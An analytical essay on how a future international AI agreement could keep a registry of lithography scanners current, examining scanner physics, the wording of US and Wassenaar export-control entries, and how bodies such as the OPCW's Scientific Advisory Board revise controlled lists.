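# Updating a treaty's list of controlled chipmaking tools as technology changes

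## What the list would contain and why it would change

A lithography machine, or scanner, prints the circuit pattern of a computer chip onto a silicon wafer. Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit AI by controlling the chips used to train large systems, all of which are made with scanners. A treaty could therefore keep a registry of each scanner's location and holder. The registry would depend on a list defining each class of machine it covers. Manufacturers keep building different machines, so the parties would have to revise the list. The rules for revising it would largely determine whether the registry still covered the machines that mattered ten or twenty years after signature.

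No treaty of this kind exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) refers to international AI agreements only as a future possibility, for which chip export controls could be a testing ground. The published draft treaties mention lithography equipment in general terms and leave the list to an annex that nobody has written. Claims about how the parties would revise the list are therefore inferences, mostly from lists that governments have revised for decades: the schedules of the chemical weapons treaty, the export-control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement (a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses), and the lists of nuclear equipment whose export requires safeguards in the receiving country.

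### How a scanner prints, and what limits it

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, exposes the resist to a pattern of light, develops it, and etches away the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. A scanner exposes the resist by sending light through a patterned plate called a mask, or reflecting light off one. It shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer, then shifts the wafer slightly and prints again. Finishing a wafer can take hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the scanner market. Most public technical detail about scanners comes from ASML, which has an interest in describing them favorably.

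The exposure sets the smallest feature that the fab can print, and so how many transistors fit on a chip. The industry uses a simple relation for this, the Rayleigh criterion:

feature size = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 accounts for everything else in the process, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25. A shorter wavelength, a larger aperture or a lower k1 produces finer features.

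Take a scanner that uses light of 193 nanometres (nm) with an aperture of 1.35. At the k1 limit it prints features of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. The same sum for the other two classes that matter here gives:

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Finest feature at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 6 nm |

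These are floors for a single exposure, and real production runs above them. (The name of a chip generation, such as "7 nm", is a label and does not measure any feature.)

Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools have a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* explains that a numerical aperture (NA) above 1 would be impossible without the water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) required a completely different machine. Most materials, including lenses, absorb its 13.5 nm light, so the optics are very smooth mirrors in a vacuum. High-NA EUV uses the same wavelength and raises the NA from 0.33 to 0.55.

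A fab can also get below the floor without buying a better scanner. In multi-patterning, it exposes or processes one layer several times, so that the lines of a second coarse pattern fall in the gaps of the first. This requires good overlay, which is how closely a machine aligns one printed pattern with another, measured in nanometres. One of ASML's immersion scanners, the NXT:2100i, achieves 1.3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Two scanners with the same wavelength and aperture can differ a good deal in usefulness, because the one with better overlay is better for multi-patterning.

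Multi-patterning makes it possible to produce some advanced chips without EUV. Tom's Hardware reports that immersion DUV can reach the 7 nm generation and even 5 nm, but needs up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nm, compared with nine with EUV. Even in 3 nm chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most advanced processors, EUV prints only a handful of critical layers and immersion DUV prints most of the rest. Advanced chips therefore require scanners, and economical mass production requires EUV, but a state willing to accept slower production, more masks and more spoiled wafers can go some way without it. A registry confined to EUV machines would leave out the machines that do most of the printing.

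### Why a treaty would register scanners

The argument for monitoring chip production starts from how hard chips are to find afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that a limit on AI training needs two assurances: that parties use their declared computers as they claim, and that nobody is running undeclared ones. The second is harder to provide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a fuller search would do better, but there would still be millions of chips to look for.

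Production is easier to watch because so few firms are involved. ASML alone makes EUV machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could monitor every new chip from the fab onward and, in the worst case, halt production. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred tracking chips through their supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Their reasons included the small number of firms in the chain and distributed training, which could let many modest data centres act as one large one and make searching for a single giant site pointless.

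The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that monitors fabs and the key inputs to chipmaking. The commentary gives EUV machines as an example. Fabs that cannot feasibly be monitored would have to stop production. Sales of AI chips between parties would carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

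The reason for the difference is that AI chips are useful for a few years, while chipmaking capacity keeps producing for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain under the treaty's protection and then withdraws. ASML's figures support the premise that capacity lasts, at least for scanners. About 95% of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, many with a second owner. Chipmaking machines are also few enough to register. ASML sold 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and inspectors can record a few hundred machines a year individually, which they cannot do for millions of chips.

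A registry of scanners would go further than most of the literature. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six track chip production and only two put export controls on fab equipment. None of the policy categories they compared is a registry of the machines themselves. They do suggest that tracking equipment alongside chips would strengthen controls on fabs if the computing power needed for a violation keeps falling.

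Their analysis also contains the best reason to doubt that the registry would matter much. They argue that a covert fab able to make frontier AI chips is infeasible today, and that by the time a smaller one became feasible, hidden data centres would be the weaker point because they would be smaller than the fab and harder to find. If so, the registry adds little against secret fabs in the near term. It would do more against the openly built capacity that worries Scher and colleagues, since the other parties could see from it how many machines a state leaving the treaty could take with it.

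### Articles, annexes and two ways to change them

Treaties of this type usually have articles, which set out the main obligations and the institutions that run the treaty, and annexes, which contain technical detail such as lists, numbers and inspection procedures. Both bind the parties, and the practical difference is how hard they are to change.

An amendment changes a treaty's articles and normally needs ratification, which in many countries means a vote in the legislature. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it at a special conference has ratified or accepted it, so a delay in one country's legislature can hold it up. A technical change to an annex follows a simpler procedure and doesn't need ratification. In 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands used that procedure to propose a change to Schedule 1, the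 convention's list of the most strictly controlled chemicals, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention.

A list in an annex is easy to change only if the treaty's rules on changes make it so. The Chemical Weapons Convention generally allows the simpler procedure for annexes only on matters "of an administrative or technical nature", and it excludes some annex provisions entirely, including the part of the verification annex that covers challenge inspections (inspections that one state demands of another at short notice). But all changes to the annex that lists chemicals go through the simpler procedure, whatever their nature.

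Without that sentence, a state that disliked a new listing could argue that the change was political and so needed an amendment. A state could make the same argument, with some merit, if a new entry covered its scanner industry, because adding a machine to the list can impose costs on one party and none on the others. A treaty on chipmaking tools would probably need an equally flat rule for its equipment list.

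The existing drafts define chipmaking equipment without giving a wavelength, an aperture or an overlay figure. Scher and colleagues define it as anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. They list several examples, starting with lithography, and note in brackets that a more complete list would need an annex. The treaty text on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same definition and the same note. The draft agreement does include a procedure for revising technical definitions, in which either the United States or China can veto a change. An open-ended definition may be good enough for a ban on transfers, where officials can judge each sale, but a registry needs a more precise one because the holder of a machine has to know whether to declare it.

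### What would make the list out of date

Three kinds of change would put a scanner list under strain, and they fail in different places.

High-NA EUV machines are better versions of a class of tool that the list would already contain. They use the same light and come from the same manufacturer, ASML, which expects them to start supporting volume production in 2027. Whether an existing entry covers them depends on its wording. Even if it does, the registry's calculations change, because a high-NA machine prints in one exposure what an ordinary EUV machine may need two or three to print, so a fab needs fewer machines for the same output. Smaller improvements have a similar effect. ASML's NXE:3800E, an EUV model with the ordinary 0.33 aperture, processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, and the company has upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to that full specification.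 A scanner can therefore become more capable after the parties have registered it, without being sold or moved.

A patterning method outside the listed classes poses a different problem. Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into the resist instead of projecting an image, so limits on wavelength and numerical aperture could not be applied to it. ASML notes that "lithography" in chipmaking typically means the kind that uses light, so an entry that said only "lithography equipment" could start a dispute over whether it covers nanoimprint machines. Multi-patterning is partly the same problem, though it involves no new machine, because it lets an older scanner do the work for which the parties listed a newer one. An inspector can read the wavelength and aperture in the Rayleigh relation off a specification sheet, but k1 in that relation and the number of exposures depend on how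 the fab uses the machine after delivery.

The last kind of change occurs when a country that used to import its scanners builds one of a listed kind itself. The scanner's wavelength and aperture may fit an existing entry exactly, but it could be hard to learn that the machine exists. Sales contracts, export licences and service visits for an imported scanner are recorded in another country, while records of a domestic one are kept only at home. The registry would therefore depend on the state declaring the scanner or on someone else finding out. Export controls also give importers a reason to build their own. Chinese customers bought an estimated 70% of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2024, stockpiling ahead of tighter Dutch export rules, according to Tom's Hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips,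 but they still judge that monitoring production is feasible.

A treaty might slow these changes by restricting the research behind them. The same draft agreement would class advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips as restricted research, which its technical body would either monitor or prohibit. If the parties kept to that, new scanners would appear less often and the list would need fewer revisions. But high-NA EUV already exists, and fabs use the same scanners for phone processors and other chips that the draft does not try to stop, so the parties would still have to negotiate over some machines.

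## How a list entry is worded and which new machines it catches

Before the parties to a treaty could register a scanner, its holder would have to know whether the list covered it. Export-control officials have dealt with the same question for decades, because the wording of their lists determines which sales need a licence. They define machines in four main ways: by model name, measured performance, function, or the maker's intended purpose. Most entries combine several of these. A registry would require holders to declare listed machines rather than ask permission to sell them, so the same wording can have different drawbacks there.

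### Four ways to define a machine

A list of model names is the easiest to apply, because the holder only has to read the plate on the machine, and nothing gets onto the list by mistake. But the list goes out of date whenever a manufacturer launches a model or changes a suffix. Press reports on Dutch export controls, for instance, name two of ASML's immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, write in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that most of the immersion machines Chinese firms bought in 2024 belonged to the "NXT:1980Fi" series. A list that named only the NXT:1980i would leave room to argue about whether it covered the 1980Fi, and it would miss any scanner from a new manufacturer. Governments may announce controls by model name, but they tend to legislate by specification. The Dutch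 regulations identify equipment by technology use or performance threshold, according to *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation from CSIS, another Washington think tank.

A performance entry covers any machine that meets a stated number, whoever built it, but technology can improve in ways the number doesn't measure. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which maintains the US control list, treated a DRAM chip (a computer's ordinary working memory) as advanced if its half-pitch, half the distance between repeating lines, was 18 nm or less (Federal Register, 2023). Fourteen months later, BIS replaced that test because chipmakers could fit in far more memory at the same half-pitch by using more compact cells or stacking them (Federal Register, 2024). The new test uses the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square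 millimetre. Multi-patterning weakens a scanner entry in much the same way, since it produces a better chip from a machine with the same specifications.

An entry can also use the wrong parameters. In the same 2024 revision, BIS removed a vacuum requirement from two entries on deposition equipment, which lays down films on the wafer, because the pressure varies from one system to another. It deleted a third entry, 3B001.d.11, which had been on the list for a little over a year, after finding that the parameters didn't cover the equipment BIS had meant to control.

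A functional entry covers any machine "capable of" a given result. It should keep covering new machines however they work, but it also covers old ones. BIS used the phrase in its first controls on advanced chipmaking tools, in October 2022, and companies objected. One commenter pointed out that an entry on tungsten deposition covered equipment that fabs had used for 90 nm and older chips for more than two decades. Another entry, on thin cobalt layers, covered tools that had been making 65 nm chips for over ten years. In its 2023 Federal Register rule, BIS dropped the cobalt entry and replaced "capable of" in several others, mostly with forms of "designed to", because the phrase could unintentionally capture equipment for older chips. The problem would be worse for scanners, because whether a machine was "capable of" making 7 nm chips would depend on how many exposures and spoiled wafers a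 fab was willing to accept.

"Designed to" and "specially designed" narrow an entry considerably because they refer to the maker's purpose. Users can still put a tool to other uses. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, has tested an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm production. Purpose is also hard to prove, since the evidence is in the manufacturer's own files. "Specially designed" is more useful for parts. The US entry on chipmaking equipment extends to "specially designed" components and accessories, so a lens or light source that meets that description is covered even when it ships separately.

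Export controls also have catch-all clauses, which depend on what the exporter knows about the end use. BIS confirmed in 2023 that an exporter who knows that listed equipment will go into chip production in China, but doesn't know whether the chips are advanced, needs a licence. A distributor that can't tell its customers apart needs one for every shipment. BIS also conceded that a related clause, on supplies for Chinese toolmakers, had been too broad, and limited it to items on the control list. In a registry, the duty to declare would fall on the holder, who knows what the machine is for. A clause covering any machine that patterns listed chips might therefore be less burdensome in a registry than in export control, though it would give inspectors little help against a holder who lied.

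### The lithography entry, clause by clause

In the Wassenaar Arrangement's list the lithography entry is number 3.B.1.f. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls in EU law. Its source is the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, according to *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The United States numbers its entry 3B001.f and has added clauses of its own. The version in the 2024 rule in the Federal Register contains six:

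| Clause | Machines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| f.1.a | Steppers and scanners using optical or X-ray methods | Wavelength shorter than 193 nm |
| f.1.b | Steppers and scanners using optical or X-ray methods | Wavelength of 193 nm or longer, calculated feature size of 45 nm or less, and overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| f.2 | Imprint machines | Capable of features of 45 nm or less |
| f.3 | Mask-making machines with an electron, ion or laser beam | Spot size under 65 nm with image placement under 17 nm, or second-layer overlay error under 23 nm |
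| f.4 | Electron-beam machines that write directly on the device | Beam of 15 nm or less, or overlay error under 27 nm |
| f.5 | Imprint machines | Overlay better than 1.5 nm |

The wavelength clause, f.1.a, is the simplest. It has no resolution or overlay limit, so it covers a laboratory EUV prototype that processes one wafer an hour as well as a production machine. That is a false inclusion if the aim is to control trade in production tools, but the prototype might well be worth including in a registry as an early sign of a new supplier. The wavelength is also hard to misstate, because it determines the light source, the optics and the resist. The clause is identical in an older US wording, the 2023 and 2024 versions, and a later European draft.

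In 2023, BIS added a separate definition of EUV as wavelengths greater than 5 nm and less than 124 nm. The scanner clause doesn't use this definition, but the clauses on related equipment do, including those on EUV pellicles (thin membranes that keep dust off the mask) and on machines that coat wafers with EUV resist.

For machines at 193 nm or above, f.1.b applies only if a machine meets both the feature size and overlay criteria. Most of the argument about Chinese chipmaking concerns this clause. Its feature size comes from a formula. The imprint clause, f.2, sets a feature size of 45 nm but gives no formula, so the holder of an imprint machine would have to work out what it can print from tests or the maker's claims. A note to f.2 lists four kinds of tool that the clause includes, among them nanoimprint and hot embossing, so imprinting counts as lithography.

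BIS added f.5 in 2024, although f.2 already covered any imprint machine that could print 45 nm features. BIS applied the special licence requirement for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo to f.5 but not to f.2. The limit in f.5 reads "1.5" with no unit. BIS gives the unit as nanometres in its explanation in the same rule, but if a treaty annex had the same omission, all the parties would have to accept a correction.

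The beam clauses rely on measured properties. Clause f.3 covers machines that make masks using electron, ion or laser beams. Clause f.4 covers machines that draw a pattern directly onto the device, but it mentions only electron beams.

None of the six clauses sets a limit on speed. That may not matter much for export control, since buyers rarely run production scanners slowly. A registry meant to show how many chips a country could make would also need throughput, either as a threshold in the entry or as a figure that holders report for each machine. A reported figure seems better because manufacturers raise the throughput of installed machines, and under a threshold each upgrade would raise the question of whether the machine now belonged on the list.

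### The constant in the feature-size formula

The feature size in f.1.b is the "minimum resolvable feature size", and the entry calculates it as

feature size = K × wavelength / numerical aperture

This is the Rayleigh relation with the process factor k1 replaced by a constant K that the entry fixes. Because K doesn't vary by fab, the result depends only on the wavelength and aperture on the specification sheet, and two inspectors who read the sheet correctly will always agree. The "feature size" is therefore a calculated value, not the size of anything the machine has printed. With K at 0.25, a limit of 45 nm means the wavelength divided by the aperture can be at most 180 nm. With K at 0.35, the same limit lowers that maximum to about 129 nm.

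The choice between those constants decides whether immersion scanners are on the list:

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Size at K = 0.35 | Size at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 72.6 nm | 51.9 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50.0 nm | 35.7 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14.3 nm | 10.2 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8.6 nm | 6.1 nm |

At K = 0.25, a 193 nm scanner meets the 45 nm limit if its aperture is at least 1.07. The most common immersion scanners meet it because their aperture is 1.35, but dry scanners can't because theirs never exceeds 1. At the older constant, K = 0.35, a scanner needs an aperture of 1.50. The aperture of a scanner that uses water can't exceed water's refractive index, which is about 1.44 at this wavelength, so the clause covered no 193 nm scanner that anyone could buy.

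*Annex a ECCN categories*, an undated copy of the US entry from the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor, has the older constant, K = 0.35, and no overlay test. The 2023 rule in the Federal Register sets K at 0.25, so the United States made the change no later than October of that year. BIS's explanation of its revisions to the clause covers the wavelength condition and the new overlay limits but not the constant. Both versions have a 45 nm limit, so a reader who compared only that number would have missed the change in K.

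The Wassenaar list probably still uses 0.35 for K. *Technical Proposals*, an undated annex on a Latvian government website that refers to a change made in 2025, offers new controls to supplement those already agreed at Wassenaar. One is a lithography clause with K at 0.25, a 45 nm limit and overlay of 1.50 nm or less. If the agreed list already used 0.25 with no overlay test, it would cover every machine in the clause, and the clause would add nothing. So the agreed list must be narrower, and the older constant would explain why. The EU list follows the Wassenaar text, so EU-wide rules would then cover EUV machines but leave immersion scanners to national rules such as the Dutch ones.

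Fedasiuk and Torres count 374 DUV scanners among ASML's 2024 shipments, of which 129 were immersion machines. Changing the constant K from 0.35 to 0.25 therefore adds about a third of a year's DUV shipments from the dominant supplier to the list, and an entry covering all DUV scanners would add the rest.

The US entry puts the formula's constant in a technical note under the clause. If a treaty put the 45 nm limit in its annex but left the formula to a guidance document that officials could revise on their own, they could add or remove an entire class of scanner without changing the limit the parties had negotiated. Officials could use this power to keep the list current, but a party whose industry suddenly came under the registry would have good reason to object.

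### Overlay, and the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i

A limit of 45 nm at K = 0.25 would by itself cover nearly every immersion scanner, including those that print chips for cars and washing machines. BIS narrowed the clause by adding a test of "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern to one it printed earlier. This accuracy is a proxy for how useful the machine is for multi-patterning.

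In October 2023 BIS wrote two overlay bands into the clause, one for 1.50 nm or less and another for anything above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm. The second was meant to cover machines like the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which a 1.50 nm limit alone would have missed. Their overlay presumably falls between 1.50 and 2.4 nm, because that band brought them under control. Neither was ASML's newest model, but Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* describes both as suited to 7 nm-class chips and possibly finer ones with multi-patterning.

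These machines are Dutch, so the US clause had limited effect on its own. A foreign product with only a small share of American content normally falls outside US jurisdiction. BIS set that share at zero for second-band scanners going into advanced chip production, so that any American part would bring them under US rules. It exempted machines from countries that had put them on their own control lists. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, when it announced that both models would need a Dutch licence. Evertiq described the step as aligning with the American restrictions of 2023. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied".

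Both countries' controls therefore went from missing the two models to covering them within a year. Fedasiuk and Torres, however, date the gap from the first US controls in 2022 and say it gave Chinese chipmakers two years to stockpile. They estimate that Chinese buyers took close to 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone. Such a delay would do less harm to a registry than to an export control, because a late entry could still require holders to declare machines already in their fabs, whereas an export control can't recall a scanner that has shipped.

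In December 2024 BIS moved the second band from the main entry to a new one, 3B993. It judged that this equipment helps to make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses in making older ones, and so didn't justify a licence requirement for whole countries or a presumption that licences would be refused. Whether these scanners need a licence now depends largely on the buyer. BIS dealt with false inclusions by treating the less capable machines more lightly, without changing the technical limits. A registry could do the same by requiring only a simple declaration for the 1.50 to 2.4 nm machines and reserving inspections for the rest.

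Overlay is a less secure basis for a list entry than wavelength. The entry defines how overlay is measured but not whose figure counts, or when. A scanner maker that wanted to keep a machine off the list could guarantee an overlay of 1.6 nm and deliver 1.4 nm, and a holder who relied on the guarantee would not have to declare the machine. The chip clause in the *Technical Proposals* handles this better, because its calculation uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

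A machine's overlay can also change after delivery, and several parts of the 2024 rule in the Federal Register address this. BIS added controls on equipment that improves the productivity of listed DUV scanners, and on software and technology that could upgrade them. It also listed separate measuring machines that improve a scanner's overlay, either by mapping the wafer's shape before exposure or by checking the printed pattern afterwards and sending corrections back. BIS warned suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a customer asks them to service a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced use. A scanner registry with an overlay limit would need holders to report such changes, or would have to drop the limit and register all immersion scanners. Dropping the limit looks simpler, since the extra machines number in the hundreds and the registry would no longer depend on a measurement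 that can change after delivery.

By 2026 the debate had turned to gaps in the rules. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that older immersion scanners still reach Chinese firms that aren't on a US blacklist, and that ASML can still service the machines already in China, which need specialised maintenance about every six months. They add that buyers might assemble scanners from parts bought elsewhere. They want limits based on what a tool can do, a presumption of refusal for all of China, and an end to servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban sales and servicing of such equipment.

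They are partly wrong about the existing rules. They write that current controls focus on the chip generation or the buyer's declared use, and propose measurable limits on wavelength, aperture and overlay instead, but the US entry has had all three since 2023 at the latest. Their case is better read as an argument that BIS drew the overlay line too low and put weak restrictions on the machines above it. An immersion scanner with overlay worse than 2.4 nm falls outside both bands, and one between 1.50 and 2.4 nm can go to many Chinese buyers unless other rules stop it.

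Concern about these machines rests on an estimate that the roughly 90 scanners bought in 2024 could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers. The inputs point to a somewhat lower figure. Fedasiuk and Torres allow each machine 2.4 million exposures a year, or 275 an hour without a stop, so 90 machines would make 216 million. They count a little over 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip, of which a dozen or so need two to four exposures on an older tool. That is roughly 90 to 115 exposures per wafer, or about two million wafers a year if immersion scanners did every step. Using dry scanners for some of the coarser layers would raise the total, while maintenance would lower it. Even a tenth of two million would probably cover the 1.6 million logic dies (the processor parts of its chips) that Huawei, SMIC's main customer, wants in 2026, since a wafer holds dozens of them. So these scanners still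 matter at the lower figure, and a registry that left them out would miss a good deal of capacity.

### How the entry copes with other ways of patterning

Entry f.1.a covers high-NA EUV scanners because they use 13.5 nm light, whatever their aperture, so it needed no revision when ASML built them. It would also cover an EUV scanner from a new manufacturer, though the parties could only apply it if they knew about the machine. The entry doesn't distinguish high-NA machines from ordinary EUV ones. If the parties wanted to count the two separately, they could use the resolution formula with K = 0.25 and set a threshold of 8 nm, which is equivalent to an aperture of about 0.42 and falls between the two types. They would have time to add this threshold before high-NA machines reach volume production, if ASML keeps to its schedule.

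The remaining methods are further from replacing scanners in leading-edge production and are useful here mainly for testing the wording. It must be clear whether an entry covers a machine before anyone knows whether the machine will succeed.

Nanoimprint is on the list by name. In 2024 BIS considered it serious enough to set overlay bands for it, as it had for DUV. Machines with overlay better than 1.5 nm fall under f.5, and those between 1.5 and 4.0 nm fall under the lighter entry, 3B993. BIS described both groups as capable of producing advanced chips. For DUV the lighter band stops at 2.4 nm, so the American rules cover less accurate machines for the newer method. The false inclusions come from f.2, whose note also covers hot embossing and micro-contact printing. Laboratories use both for optical and biological devices as well as for electronics, and the clause covers any such tool that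 can print 45 nm features, however slowly.

An electron-beam machine can draw a pattern directly on the wafer without a mask. It is slow, because the beam has to visit every part of the pattern, and the industry mostly uses such beams to make masks. Clause f.4 catches the usual design, in which the machine steers a focused beam across the wafer. It would also catch many research instruments, because a 15 nm beam size doesn't indicate how many wafers a machine can process. The clause would miss a machine that projected a whole pattern at once by passing electrons through a mask, because that machine has no "deflected focused electron beam". Clause f.1 wouldn't cover it either, since f.1 is limited to optical and X-ray methods. An ion-beam writer would also fall outside f.4, although a separate clause covers ion implanters, which drive charged atoms into the wafer, if they can write patterns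 directly.

The list covers X-ray lithography more clearly, because clause f.1 explicitly mentions X-ray methods and the wavelength is far below 193 nm. But the clause covers only machines that step across the wafer, exposing or scanning one field at a time, so it would not cover a machine that exposed the entire wafer at once. The controls on supporting equipment also leave a gap, because they apply to EUV as BIS defines it, which goes no shorter than 5 nm. The list would include pellicles and resist-coating machines for a scanner working at 6 nm but not for one at 4 nm, though it would include both scanners.

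Directed self-assembly escapes the entry almost completely. The fab prints a coarse guide pattern and coats it with a polymer whose molecules have two parts that repel each other. When the fab heats the wafer, the parts separate into regular stripes much finer than the guide, and etching removes one set of them. The scanner prints only the guide pattern, so a fab may use a listed scanner just for this easier step, or an unlisted dry scanner may be enough. The rest of the equipment is a coating machine and an oven, and no lithography clause covers either. Clause 3B001.n covers equipment designed for coating or baking EUV resist, so it would catch the coater if the maker had originally designed it for that purpose, but not an otherwise identical coater designed for another resist. Another clause, on reshaping EUV patterns, requires a stream of directed particles, so heating the wafer doesn't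 qualify.

To cover self-assembly deliberately, drafters would have to define the equipment by its result, for instance as anything that produces features below a certain size on a wafer. That would bring back the "capable of" wording that BIS removed from its deposition entries in 2023, which also covered older tools. In a registry, covering those tools would mean extra paperwork rather than the lost sales it caused under export controls, so drafters might accept it for a method that no other clause covers. They would probably still want a minimum throughput to exclude university laboratories.

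## How expert bodies notice and assess new machines

Keeping a list current takes two kinds of work. One is finding machines that the wording already covers, because an entry may cover a new scanner that nobody outside the factory knows about. The other is spotting machines that the wording misses and proposing new text. Governments have set up expert bodies mainly to propose text. A chipmaking list with broad entries would depend more on finding machines, which most existing bodies would struggle to do.

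### Four bodies and how they work

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, whom the Director-General appoints as individual scientists rather than government delegates. In 2016 Christopher Timperley, a British defence chemist, chaired the board, with Cheng Tang of China as his deputy, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Third Session* (2016). The board advises the Director-General, who formally responds to its reports and passes the advice on to member states. It can recommend that states consider changing a list, but the states have to draft the new entries themselves.

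The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board works mostly from open evidence. Its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) drew on the board's earlier reports and working groups, a chemists' workshop in Switzerland, an advisory panel's report, the literature and members' expertise, but not on intelligence reports or company records. When the board wanted to know whether factories were using the most strictly controlled chemicals as intermediates, it could only recommend that states find out.

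The Wassenaar Experts Group is made up of government delegations. Any of the 42 participating states can bring it a proposal backed by licensing records, advice from companies or secret intelligence. The state decides how much of that evidence to show the others. The delegates negotiate the entry's wording and send it to the annual plenary for agreement. In 2025 they revised entries on lasers and imaging sensors and dropped some underwater vision equipment that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Russia belongs to Wassenaar but China doesn't, so the group has no Chinese delegates to question about a Chinese scanner and can judge it only from what other governments have found out.

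The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, works in a similar way. Its Technical Experts Group, also made up of government specialists, considers questions from a policy committee and recommends changes to the NSG's lists. China is one of the 48 members, so a Chinese specialist could correct a mistaken claim about Chinese equipment or could choose not to. The Wassenaar experts informally discuss list entries with their NSG counterparts.

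The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, relies on a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Many of its members work in the industries that use the chemicals. Governments nominate them, but they serve as individuals and must disclose their interests. They report on which substitutes work, what they cost and how soon they could replace a controlled chemical, and leave policy to the parties. The protocol requires an assessment at least every four years, whether or not there has been an incident.

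| Body | Members | Main evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 25 individual scientists | Published science, members' expertise | Advice |
| Wassenaar Experts Group | Delegations from 42 governments | Whatever governments choose to share, including secrets | Draft list text |
| NSG Technical Experts Group | Government specialists from 48 members | Whatever governments choose to share, including secrets | Recommended list changes |
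| Montreal Protocol panel | Individual experts, many from industry | Industry knowledge, published data | Assessments and options |

The ozone panel has the easiest job of the four, because a company with a new refrigerant wants customers to hear about it. A state that builds scanners to escape export controls has good reason to keep quiet about them, so the chemical weapons board is the more useful comparison. It once had to assess a class of weapons that its makers had kept secret.

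### The Novichok agents before 2018

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed late in the Cold War. The OPCW board learned the name from a publication by a former Soviet scientist who reported working on them. In its 2012 report, the board wrote that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" for a technical assessment. According to the OPCW, a paper for the 2013 review conference noted that the board had made no specific recommendation to review or amend the schedules, although some observers had proposed one.

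The schedules stayed as they were. On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Kelle (2022), a senior OPCW official at the time, recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the matter reached the OPCW's agenda only after this attack. At Britain's request, an OPCW team took blood and environmental samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The Director-General then asked member states for information on new nerve agents and asked the board for a review. This time the board recommended considering whether the schedules should change. The new entries took effect in June 2020, about 27 months after the attack.

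The board's caution in 2012 is defensible. A schedule entry identifies chemicals by their structure, and an entry based on one man's account might have listed the wrong compounds. The board also thought leaving the chemicals off the schedules did little harm, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not a schedule names it.

This standard of evidence is a problem because people who develop secret weapons don't submit them for peer review. A body that waits for peer-reviewed work will usually learn of a secret programme only after somebody has used its weapons. Some governments probably knew more than the board did. Within ten days of the poisoning, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had for many years failed to declare programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected the accusations. The board had no power to make Britain or any other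 state hand over whatever evidence it held.

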